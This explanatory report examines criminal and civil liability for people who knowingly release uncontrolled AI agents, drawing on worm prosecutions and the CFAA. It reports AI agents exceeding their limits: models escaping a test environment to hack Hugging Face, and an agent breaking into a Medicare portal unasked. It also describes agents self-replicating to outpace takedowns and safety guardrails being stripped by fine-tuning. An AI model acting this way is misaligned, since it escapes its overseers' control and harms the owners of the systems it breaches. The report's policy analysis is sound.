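# Legal deterrence and liability for knowingly releasing uncontrolled AI agents

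## What it means to release an uncontrolled AI agent, and how law tries to prevent it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal, which may include running code, sending messages or spending money. Most agents are run by someone who checks on them occasionally and can switch them off. An uncontrolled agent runs with nobody supervising it and no reliable way to stop it. Some people may release one deliberately, out of curiosity, for money or on principle. Governments can try to discourage such releases with criminal penalties, civil liability for the damage, and rules requiring agents to carry identification so that investigators can find the person behind an agent.

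Releasing an uncontrolled AI agent resembles releasing a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, as the Morris worm did in 1988. Unlike a worm, which follows a fixed script, an agent can work out its next step as it goes, so even rare releases could matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person releasing one capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. The demonstrations it cites were ineffective, so the argument concerns agents more capable than those of early 2025. If the argument is right, a law that deterred 99 in 100 people from releasing such agents might not be enough, although the same rate would be a great success for a law against burglary.

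### Supervision, stopping and release

An agent that runs around the clock can still be under human control. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents day and night on isolated cloud machines, giving them their own email accounts and the power to install software. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the servers of its developer, the company or group that trained it. Every thirty minutes, the software prompted each agent to review its standing tasks. But each agent had an owner who could change or revoke its permissions, and the agents mostly asked people for instructions, even after an owner had told one of them to act on its own.

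There are usually several ways to stop an agent like this. Its owner can end the process or cut off its money, and the hosting company can shut down the machine. If the agent reaches its model through the developer's servers, the developer can ban the account. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that open-weight models remove this last kill switch. The paper also distinguishes autonomous agents, which act without continuous oversight but which some higher power may still be able to take over, from sovereign agents, which no higher power can override. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet does not make it sovereign, because whoever runs the servers can still turn them off.

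*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent might get past that obstacle, using four levels of independence. At Level 1, a person pays for everything, and switching off the process stops the agent. At Level 2, the agent's expected revenue covers its computing, tools and transaction fees, but it still runs on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. A Level 3 agent rents new machines and copies itself onto them. It persists once new copies appear faster than hosts can remove old ones (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). At Level 4, it also rewrites its own tools and tactics when platforms block it. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agent keeps running whatever its creator later wants.

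An agent at Level 3 or 4 is plainly uncontrolled. A Level 2 agent may be too, if the person who launched it has thrown away the passwords and the hosting company doesn't know what is running on its machine. There will be borderline cases, because the definition depends heavily on the word "reliable". In April 2026 Qu and colleagues thought that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, partly because agents completed only 2.5% of freelance-style jobs in one benchmark. That result dates from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about what someone could launch today. An agent also doesn't have to support itself for years to do harm, since it could do harm even if it ran out of money after ten days.

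A release means setting an uncontrolled agent running while knowing that nobody will supervise it and nobody can reliably stop it. The releaser is the person who does this, whether or not they built the model.

Suppose a person downloads an open-weight model, installs it as an agent on rented servers, and tells it to keep itself running and earn money. The person hands over a wallet and the passwords to the hosting accounts, keeps no copies, and has no other way to stop the agent. The instructions don't mention breaking the law. But an agent that pursues revenue over a long period may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, and Qu and colleagues warn that even agents launched for harmless purposes could drift toward such activities. The legal difficulty is that the person meant to release the agent but may not have meant any particular crime that follows.

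### Accidents and carelessness

Knowing release differs from a laboratory's failure to contain a system under test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Ortutay (2026) describes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed inadequate containment. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes systems that break into other computers or out of their own confinement, both of which have happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. These terms describe the AI system's behavior, whereas release is a person's act, and a released agent has no confinement to break out of. The law is unclear about who is liable in the laboratory cases, as Stan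 (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. In a knowing release, the obvious defendant is the person who released the agent, if that person can be found.

Ordinary carelessness by a user is also different from knowingly releasing an uncontrolled agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection, which sets a swarm of AI agents to work. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The user was at most vaguely aware of what was happening and never chose to give up control of anything.

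Some cases fall between these two stories. Somebody may start an agent carelessly, find out months later that it is still trading on a forgotten account, and leave it running because it is profitable. There was no single moment of release, but from the day of the discovery the person knows, as a deliberate releaser would, that the agent is running uncontrolled. Another person may suspect that an agent is beyond their control and take care not to check. Under the criminal law doctrine of willful blindness, people who deliberately avoid learning a critical fact count as knowing it.

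### Who might do it

Qu and colleagues expect some people to launch agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, and compare these experimenters to the people who started Bitcoin and the World Wide Web. An early partial example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey began as a performance piece. According to Hu and colleagues, it ran its own social media account and secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

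People who release agents for profit also have a reason to make them independent, since an agent that can move between platforms is harder for any one platform to suspend. But they have a reason to keep a connection too. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent's copies share a wallet with their creator or pay the creator a kind of tax on their surplus, and expect these to appear before fully independent wallets do. A creator who can empty a shared wallet still has some control over the agents, so the people most motivated by profit may not be the ones who give up the most control.

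Provocateurs want attention or alarm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes one example, in which someone told the 2023 agent ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity". Ideologues act on a conviction. The same paper mentions people who oppose any restriction on AI development and others who may come to think that AI systems deserve rights and freedom. The people Hu and colleagues interviewed gave milder reasons for building agents outside anyone's control: privacy, resistance to censorship, and community ownership. All these people can use shared tools such as Automaton, an open-source program for running agents that, according to slides by Wang, has self-replication built in.

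The anonymous operator is defined by a circumstance rather than a motive, so any of the others on the list may also be anonymous. Anonymity is listed separately because a threat of punishment depends heavily on finding someone to punish.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds significant uncertainty about how common these motives are and whether the people who hold them could direct future systems to undermine human control. Hu and colleagues put the number of decentralized agents already deployed in the thousands. This is good evidence that people will build agents meant to escape central control, but we can infer little from it about how many of them would accept serious harm to strangers as a result.

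### Crimes, torts and states of mind

The law can treat a release as a crime, a tort, or both. A crime is an offense against the public, which the state prosecutes with the immediate purpose of punishment. A tort is a private wrong for which the victim sues for compensation. According to Earlham College's *Crimes v. Torts*, criminal law emphasizes the defendant's moral wrong, while tort law emphasizes the victim's injury. Lumen Learning uses homicide as an example of an act that can be both. If the agent on the rented servers empties a small firm's bank account, a prosecutor might charge the releaser and the firm might sue. The prosecutor would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while the firm would generally need to show only that its version was more likely than not.

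Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. American lawyers usually rank guilty mental states using the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains the ranking with the example of a customer holding a glass in a crowded rooftop restaurant. The table below compares that customer with a person who releases an agent that later steals.

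| Mental state | The glass on the rooftop | The releaser |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Throws it at someone below, hoping to hit | Wants the agent to steal |
| Knowledge | Drops it on a crowd, all but certain it will hit somebody, though that is not the aim | Has some other aim, but is practically certain the agent will steal |
| Recklessness | Leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall and hit someone | Is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk of theft, and goes ahead |
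| Negligence | Leaves it on the ledge without noticing a danger that a reasonable person would see | Never thinks of theft, though a reasonable person would |
| Strict liability | State of mind is irrelevant | State of mind is irrelevant |

Strict liability is rare in criminal law. The Congressional Research Service gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects, on the reasoning that anyone who handles them should expect regulation.

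The person in the simple case will most often be reckless, the third level of culpability. Recklessness requires that the person actually be aware of the risk and that taking it be, in the Code's words, a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave. Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea* that the Code also allows a different mental state for each element of an offense. This suits the problem well, because a statute could require that the defendant knew the agent was beyond control and was merely reckless about the harm. Federal law has no such uniform scheme. A commission that reported in 1971 counted 78 different mental-state terms in the main federal criminal code alone, so the required mental state depends on the wording of each statute.

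The mental state a law requires can decide a case. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), as the American Law Institute (2021) summarizes it, Justice Elena Kagan treated recklessness as less blameworthy than purpose or knowledge, because a reckless person cares too little about a risk but has not made a deliberate choice with full awareness of the harm. A law that punished only purposeful or knowing harm would not cover an experimenter who released an agent sincerely hoping it would cause no harm.

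Two older cases discussed in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* suggest how a prosecutor might prove awareness of risk. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide over fuel-tank fires in the Pinto, and the jury acquitted. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after two dogs killed a neighbor. Knoller had heard repeated warnings, there had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold the dogs. *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that a general awareness of danger is unlikely to make an AI developer criminally liable. Someone who knowingly releases an uncontrolled agent looks closer to Knoller in one respect, because they chose to be unable to control it, but they may have had no warning about that particular agent. Their preparations could still be evidence that they knew of the risk. Hu and colleagues mention that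 a few hours of extra training can strip an open-weight model of its safety guardrails, and somebody who did that before releasing an agent would struggle to deny having seen the risk.

Foster notes that motive is now generally separate from mental state, so a person can be guilty even with the best of motives. Someone who releases an agent because they believe it should be free, knowing that it may well rob people, is still reckless.

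### When the threat works

Whether such laws prevent anything depends on what potential releasers expect to happen to them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an economics article from 1968, assumes that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. In Becker's notation the expected utility of an offense is

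EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain and f is the punishment converted into its equivalent in money. U measures how much the person values each outcome. The gain includes "psychic" income as well as cash, so satisfaction and fame count. For somebody who is neutral about risk, the formula reduces to a comparison. Let B be the benefit of releasing the agent over and above the person's next-best option, and S the sanction. The person releases if

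B > p × S

The chance of conviction is itself a product. Investigators have to identify the releaser, prosecutors have to bring charges, and a court has to convict. Suppose that the release is worth $20,000 to the person with the rented servers and that investigators identify 5% of such people. Prosecutors charge 80% of those identified and courts convict 75% of those charged, which makes a 60% chance of conviction once identified. Prison, fines and a ruined career together feel as bad as losing $500,000. The expected cost is then

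0.05 × 0.60 × $500,000 = $15,000

and the threat fails, since $15,000 is less than $20,000. If investigators identify 10% of releasers, the expected cost rises to $30,000 and the threat succeeds. The tipping point is an identification rate of just under 7%.

Legislators could also achieve this by raising the sanction to about $667,000, or courts and prosecutors could do so by convicting more than 80% of those identified. In this simple version, an equal percentage increase in any factor has the same effect. But the conviction rate cannot exceed 100%, and if investigators identify only 3% of releasers, the expected cost is at most $15,000 even when conviction is certain. Very harsh penalties can also backfire because, as Becker observes, judges and juries may become unwilling to convict.

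People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will fear a 3% chance of losing $500,000 more than a guaranteed $15,000 loss, while someone who enjoys risk will fear it less. Becker shows that for people who enjoy risk, a rise in the chance of conviction deters more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment. Data from the 1960s on seven major felonies in the United States, including burglary and car theft, usually fit that pattern, but they provide little direct evidence about people who run software at home.

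The model requires that the releaser know, or at least suspect, that the law forbids the act, and that the releaser dislike the sanction. Investigators must also have a real chance of finding the releaser, and the releaser must believe they do, because a risk deters only people who perceive it. Becker rejects the caricature that releasers must make explicit calculations or know everything.

Qu and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. Deterrence through liability, they write, presupposes an identifiable owner who stays accountable, and people motivated by experimentation, ideology or malice may not care much about legal risk when launching an agent costs so little. These figures support their doubt for an anonymous operator, whose expected cost falls to $3,000 with a 1% chance of identification. They also support it for a committed ideologue who values the release at $1 million, because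 a $500,000 sanction would not be enough even if conviction were certain. Experimenters seem easier to deter. If watching what happens is worth $2,000 to someone who knows that the release is a crime, the same 1% chance of identification is enough to stop them.

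## How courts treated the authors of computer worms

In October 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a worm to show how poor the security of networked computers was. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described a program meant to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention. It could enter a computer through a bug in the mail program, a bug in a program that looked up information about users, a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password, or password guessing.

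Several copies of the worm would slow a computer down and make the worm easier to notice, so it checked each computer for an existing copy and moved on if it found one. But a programmer could have defeated this check by making a clean computer report that it already had the worm, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having a copy. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and Morris counted on this happening every week or two. A computer checked seven times between shutdowns would pick up one extra copy, which would do little harm, but one checked 7,000 times would pick up a thousand. Morris had badly underestimated how often the checks would come.

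Morris released the worm on November 2, 1988, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines around the country soon crashed or froze. Morris had designed the worm so that other programmers couldn't easily kill it, and he had no way to shut it off himself. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. Universities, military sites and medical research centers each spent from $200 to more than $53,000 dealing with it.

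Morris's role stayed hidden for a few days. Another friend telephoned *The New York Times* anonymously to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong and then, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), accidentally referred to Morris as "RTM". The newspaper then identified him. By the weekend FBI agents wanted to interview Morris, and the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Seeks Talk With Computer Virus Suspect* reported that his father, a computer security expert at the National Security Agency, was arranging lawyers for them both.

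PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* recounts that at the 1990 trial, the defense called the runaway copying an accident and Morris apologized on the stand. The prosecutor called it a "full-scale assault". The jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, with no prison time.

### Intending the break-in but not the damage

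The jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking statute. The 1986 version of the relevant provision covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization, damaged information on them or prevented their authorized use, and thereby caused at least $1,000 of loss. Morris had meant to get into other people's machines, but he hadn't meant to crash them. The main issue in his appeal was therefore whether prosecutors had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to both, while the government argued that it applied only to the access.

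The appeal court accepted the government's reading, as the trial judge had, though it found the text less clear than he did. The government relied on a comma separating the access from the damage, but the appeal judges did not think this settled the question, because courts had often applied a word like "intentionally" to later parts of a sentence regardless of punctuation. They looked instead at how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version punished a person who *knowingly* accessed a computer without authorization and *knowingly* used, altered or destroyed information in it. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and dropped the second. The judges reasoned that Congress could have kept the earlier structure if it had wanted prosecutors to prove a mental state for the damage as well.

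The reason for the change supported the same conclusion. A Senate committee had worried that "knowingly" might cover someone who accessed another person's files by mistake. Requiring intentional access fully addresses that worry, which concerns how a person got in, not what happened afterwards.

Morris had two reasonable replies. He pointed out that congressional reports had described the new crime as "malicious damage" and said it was aimed at people who intentionally damage data. The court thought these remarks too isolated to outweigh the statute's wording and history. Morris also argued that a single "intentionally" could cover the whole sentence, because other parts of the statute stated a mental state twice only when the two were different. The court found this plausible in general, but it did not fit the 1984 version of the same provision, which had used the same mental-state word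 twice.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, because he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and anyone on the network could send mail to the other machines. The court rejected this too. Morris had exploited a flaw in the mail program rather than using it to send mail, and the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account. His permission to use some computers on the network did not extend to the rest.

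To convict Morris, prosecutors had to prove that his worm had done damage or blocked the use of computers, and that this had cost at least $1,000, but not that he wanted or foresaw it. PC Gamer therefore overstates the precedent when it says that unauthorized access became a felony even for somebody who does nothing with it. Under the holding, the person who breaks in bears the risk of miscalculating the damage. This would help a prosecutor if a releaser had told an agent to break into computers and the agent then did more damage than expected. It would help much less if the releaser never intended a break-in.

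### How Congress changed the wording

Congress was already reconsidering the statute before Morris's sentencing. In April 1990, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced *S.2476*, a bill to "clarify and expand" the prohibitions on computer abuse. Congress passed a rewrite of the statute in 1994. The text reproduced in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* no longer required a break-in and covered anyone who knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command. Intending damage was a felony, while acting with "reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of damage was a misdemeanor with up to a year in prison. Accidental damage was no longer a crime under this provision, even if it resulted from a break-in.

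Two years later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) argued that the law would "openly invite hackers to break into computer systems" if trespassers could not be prosecuted for damage that was neither intentional nor reckless. The 1996 version therefore combined the two approaches. Anyone who intentionally caused damage by transmitting a program or command committed a felony, whether or not they had permission to use the computer. Someone who intentionally broke in committed a felony if they caused damage recklessly and a misdemeanor if they caused it by accident. Authorized users who caused damage recklessly or by accident committed no crime under the provision. Congress also raised the usual threshold for financial loss from $1,000 to $5,000.

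| Version | Intentional damage | Reckless damage | Accidental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, person who breaks in | Felony | Felony | Felony |
| 1994, anyone who transmits a harmful program | Felony | Misdemeanor | No crime |
| 1996, person who breaks in | Felony | Felony | Misdemeanor |
| 1996, authorized user | Felony | No crime | No crime |

Under the 1994 version of the law, prosecutors would have had to show that Morris was at least reckless about crashing computers, and could then have won only a misdemeanor conviction. Under the 1996 version, the same proof would again have supported a felony conviction, and even a jury that thought the crashes were purely accidental could have convicted him of a misdemeanor.

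Someone who runs an agent on rented servers and only suspects that it may break into other systems fits the 1994 wording better than the 1996 wording, because the 1994 version punished recklessness without requiring intent to break in. Prosecutors would still have had to argue that launching an agent on one's own server "causes the transmission" of whatever the agent sends to a victim weeks later. The 1996 changes removed that argument against a reckless defendant who had not intentionally accessed anyone's computer. The U.S. Code (2008) still used the 1996 wording for intentional damage.

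### Six later outbreaks

David Smith's Melissa virus spread by email attachment in March 1999. On computers that used Microsoft Outlook, it mailed itself to the first 50 addresses in the owner's address book. If every recipient had opened it, one infected computer would have led to 50, then 2,500, then 125,000. Smith had posted the first copy to a newsgroup through a stolen America Online (AOL) account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002), a tip from AOL led to his arrest within six days. He pleaded guilty to spreading a virus with intent to cause damage and agreed that it had caused more than $80 million in damage. The federal sentencing guideline range was 46 to 57 months in prison, but the judge imposed 20 at the government's request because Smith had helped with other investigations.

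The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 caused far more damage, and nobody went to prison. Internet providers traced it to a telephone line in the Manila apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computer student, and investigators raided the apartment four days after the outbreak began. De Guzman's professors had also noticed that the worm resembled his thesis proposal, which they had rejected because the program would steal passwords. But the Philippines had no law against computer crime. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported that the president signed one in June, too late to apply to the worm. Investigators instead tried theft charges and a 1998 law on credit cards and other "access devices", which carried up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. Prosecutors decided that the 1998 law didn't cover hacking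 and that there was too little evidence of theft, and dropped the charges in August. The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001) reported that investigators were still pursuing de Guzman a year after the outbreak. Twenty years later, in an interview for a book on cybercrime, de Guzman admitted releasing the worm to steal passwords and get online for free. He said he hadn't expected it to reach the United States and Europe, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *20 Years Later, Creator of World's First Major Computer Virus Located*.

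The Netherlands did have a statute when Jan de Wit, aged 20, released a worm in February 2001 disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. De Wit had made it with a free toolkit, and he turned himself in within days. Lambers (2001), in *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus*, reports that he said he had meant no harm and only wanted to show how naive computer users were. The charge required an intent to cause damage. According to IT World Canada, the court reasoned that because de Wit worked in a computer shop and had a collection of about 7,200 viruses, he "must have been very aware of the consequences". On appeal he claimed to have posted the worm "without thinking", but the court upheld the conviction, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2002). The reasoning matters for AI agents because people able to release a dangerous one will often know a good deal about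 what it might do, and the more they know, the harder it is for them to claim that the harm never occurred to them.

Jeffrey Parson had turned 18 three weeks before he modified the Blaster worm and released his own version in August 2003. It spread from about fifty computers he had already hijacked and directed infected machines to attack a Microsoft website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005) puts the number of infected computers above 48,000. Prosecutors asked for 37 months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Minimum sentence for Blaster author* (2005), but the judge gave 18, the lowest sentence the plea agreement suggested, because of Parson's mental illness and grim home life. Sven Jaschan, a German student, was 17 when his Sasser worm began making Windows computers restart repeatedly in the spring of 2004. He confessed and received a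 suspended sentence. According to Tech Monitor, the court found that he had acted from a need for recognition rather than for money.

In 2016, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built Mirai to make money. It took over hundreds of thousands of poorly secured cameras, routers and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. According to journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2018), they rented out parts of this network of hijacked devices, or botnet, to other criminals. They pleaded guilty to conspiracy to violate the CFAA. Each received five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, including continued work with the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*.

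| Outbreak | Motive | Time to identification | How found | Charge | Sentence | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Show weak security | Within 4 days | Friend's slip to a reporter | Unauthorized access causing loss | 3 years' probation, 400 hours' service, $10,050 fine | $200 to over $53,000 per site |
| Melissa (Smith), 1999 | Unclear | 6 days | Tip from AOL | Spreading a virus with intent to damage; state computer theft | 20 months' prison, $5,000 fine | Over $80 million |
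| ILOVEYOU (de Guzman), 2000 | Free internet access | 4 days | Traced phone line, thesis proposal | Theft and misuse of access devices, both dropped | None | Up to $10 billion |
| Kournikova (de Wit), 2001 | Show users' naivety | Within days | Turned himself in | Spreading data with intent to damage | 150 hours' service | $166,827 among 55 victims |
| Blaster variant (Parson), 2003 | Unclear | 17 days | Microsoft's help; his alias resembled the worm's name | Intentionally damaging a protected computer | 18 months' prison, 100 hours' service | $1.2 million |
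| Sasser (Jaschan), 2004 | Recognition | Within 7 days | Informants seeking a reward | Computer sabotage, altering data | 21 months, suspended; 30 hours' service | $157,000 charged, probably millions |
| Mirai (Jha, White, Norman), 2016 | Money | Weeks to FBI questioning, 5 months to public naming | Journalist matched online profiles; FBI already suspected two of them | Conspiracy to violate the CFAA | 5 years' probation, 2,500 hours' service, $127,000 restitution each | No agreed total |
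| Code Red, 2001; Slammer, 2003; Conficker, 2008 | Unknown | Authors never publicly identified | Not found | None | None | No agreed total |

There is no publicly known conviction for writing the Code Red, Slammer or Conficker worms, though all three spread widely. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers in July 2001. In January 2003, Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008 onward.

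Parson's arrest resolved only part of the Blaster case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Minneapolis, Minnesota 18 year old Arrested for Developing and Releasing B Variant* (2003) announced the arrest while investigators were still looking for whoever had released the other versions, including the original that Parson had copied.

### Light sentences and uncertain damage

Only two of the people in the table went to prison. Smith's 20 months were a third of the federal maximum, and Parson's 18 months were 15% of the ten years he could have faced. De Wit faced up to four years in principle, but prosecutors took the case to a police court, which could impose at most six months in prison and imposed no prison time. A potential releaser who relied on the maximum penalties would overestimate S in p × S several times over.

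The punishments also bore little relation to the harm. Smith received one month in prison for every $4 million of admitted damage, and Parson one month for about every $67,000. Smith's fine was one sixteen-thousandth of the damage. The damage figures are unreliable, though. The FBI could document only 55 victims of the Kournikova worm, which had infected hundreds of thousands of computers. If it infected 200,000 and each infection cost the computer's owner $10 in lost time, the true damage was about twelve times the FBI's figure. The $1.2 million for Parson's worm, which Datamation attributes to the prosecution, works out at $25 a computer. The $10 billion estimate for ILOVEYOU is the largest in the table and probably the least reliable, because it depends on pricing disrupted email all over the world.

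Judges had understandable reasons for leniency. Everyone in the table whose age is known was under 25 at the time of the outbreak, except Smith, who was about thirty. Several were first-time offenders, and at least two, Morris and de Wit, said they had meant no harm. Age could make a large difference. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that Jaschan avoided jail "by the skin of his teeth", because the arrest came so close to his eighteenth birthday. Parson, only weeks older at the time of his offense, went to prison, though under another country's legal system.

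Cooperation could reduce a sentence too. Prosecutors in the Mirai case cited "substantial if not extraordinary levels of cooperation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), and recommended leniency. Rewarding cooperation probably helps catch other criminals, but it also means that offenders can benefit after an arrest from the skills they needed to commit the crime. Employers may value those skills as well. De Guzman told Reuters (2000) that he had received many job offers, and Morris became a tenured professor at MIT. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that when Alaskan prosecutors argued against prison for Jha, they mentioned that he had found work at a cybersecurity company. The calculation in the previous section counted a ruined career among the consequences of a conviction, which may be too pessimistic for a talented 20-year-old.

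A New Jersey court was harsher on Jha for separate attacks on Rutgers University. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m* reports that the court ordered him to pay $8.6 million in restitution and serve six months of home confinement. Jha was 22 and lived with his parents, so it is hard to see how he would pay that much.

### Friends, aliases and rewards

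Investigators often found these people quickly, and seldom through very technical means. A telephone trace helped identify de Guzman, a tip from AOL led to Smith, and a friend of Morris said too much. Parson used the alias "teekid", according to BetaNews' *Blaster Author Sentenced to 18 Months* (2005), and his worm became known as the "teekids" variant. C4ISRNET (2017) describes how Krebs noticed that the programming skills on Jha's LinkedIn page closely matched those that Mirai's anonymous author had listed on a hacking forum.

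Jaschan's case is the best evidence that rewards can help catch people who release worms. Microsoft set up a $5 million reward program in November 2003, and when Sasser appeared the following spring, people who knew Jaschan came forward hoping for $250,000. German police caught him within seven days of the worm's launch, according to Pinsent Masons. After his conviction, Microsoft paid the program's first reward, which two informants shared.

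A reward works by changing what a secret is worth to the people who know it. Suppose that a releaser tells three friends and that each, independently, has a 10% chance of informing on him. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If a reward raises each friend's chance to 30%, the total becomes

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

The reward changes nothing for someone who has told no friends. A person who releases an agent to impress others must tell someone or leave a clue, so rewards should work best on people with Jaschan's motive. InformationWeek's *Informants Reap Rewards For Sasser Conviction* doubted in 2005 that bounties would be enough as professional criminals replaced amateurs. Conficker gives some support to that doubt, because Microsoft offered $250,000 for its authors in 2009 and no conviction followed.

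National borders also protected some worm authors. Investigators reached de Guzman's apartment in four days but had no crime to charge him with under Philippine law. Extradition was also unlikely, because treaties generally require the act to be a crime in both countries. The new Philippine law applied only to later offenses. Similarly, a country could easily fail to outlaw the release of uncontrolled AI agents until somebody there has caused a disaster.

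### The people who do not appear

A worm author's chance of punishment was surely far lower than the 60% implied by the table, in which six of ten outbreaks ended in a conviction. These famous outbreaks attracted far more investigators than an ordinary virus would, and cases that reach court leave better records than cases that don't. In 2001 Lambers wrote that virus authors were rarely prosecuted in any country, and Associated Press' *‘Melissa’ Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison* described Smith as believed to be among the first people prosecuted for creating a virus. As a rough comparison, if the average author had written fifty of the 7,200 viruses in De Wit's collection, it would represent 144 authors, at a time when convictions were still a novelty. Many of those viruses may never have spread, and writing one without releasing it isn't necessarily a crime, so the comparison shows only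 that the table covers a small and unusual part of what people wrote.

The table contains even less information about deterrence. Suppose a thousand people want to release a destructive worm and are able to, but fear of prison stops 990 of them, so ten worms appear. If there were only ten such people and the law stopped none of them, ten worms would still appear. The court records would look the same in both cases, because people who are deterred are never charged. Distinguishing the two cases requires a statistical comparison, for instance between similar people who faced different risks of punishment.

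Parson released his worm fifteen months after Smith's sentencing, and Jaschan released Sasser about eight months after Parson's arrest. The earlier cases therefore did not deter everyone, but these dates don't show whether they deterred a great many people or nobody.

In the Mirai case, the risk of being caught did change one person's behavior. FBI agents questioned Jha and White soon after the botnet appeared. A few weeks later Jha announced on a criminal forum that he was getting out of the business because there were "lots of eyes looking at IOT now", meaning internet-connected devices, as ITPro's *Mirai* reports. But as he left, he published Mirai's source code for anyone to use, which KrebsOnSecurity interpreted as the group's attempt to distance itself from it. Other criminals used the code, including Daniel Kaye, who received a suspended sentence in Germany for failed attacks that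 knocked almost a million Deutsche Telekom customers offline, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Someone suspected of running a dangerous AI agent might likewise give copies to strangers, so that the agent's activity no longer pointed to one operator. Jha and Norman, meanwhile, built a second botnet, for advertising fraud, which infected more than 100,000 devices between December 2016 and February 2017.

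## Whether existing hacking laws cover someone who releases an AI agent

The people who wrote worms decided in advance how their programs would get into other people's computers. An AI agent can find its own way in, and it can commit a crime that the person who started it never mentioned. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On June 19, 2026, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, so it hacked into another agency's Medicare statistics portal and took data from there, although nobody had told it to break into anything.

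Hacking laws depend heavily on what a person intended, so this section compares three people. One tells an agent to break into a competitor's computers. Another is the person from the first section, who puts an agent on rented servers, gives it a wallet, tells it to earn money and gives up control. Suppose this person also expects the agent to break into somebody's computer eventually. The third works at an AI laboratory and mistakenly leaves a test environment connected to the internet. The laboratory worker has not knowingly released anything, but most of the legal argument in 2026 was about cases like the laboratory worker's.

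### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA protects almost any device connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects US commerce. The table lists the five offenses most relevant to an agent's break-ins, using the text of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization or beyond it, which yields information | 1 year; 5 years if for financial gain, to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
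| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorization or beyond it, with intent to defraud, which furthers the fraud and yields something of value | 5 years |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command, and intentionally causing unauthorized damage as a result | 1 year; 10 years with a listed harm; 20 years for serious injury; life for a death |
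| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization, and recklessly causing damage as a result | 1 year; 5 years with a listed harm |
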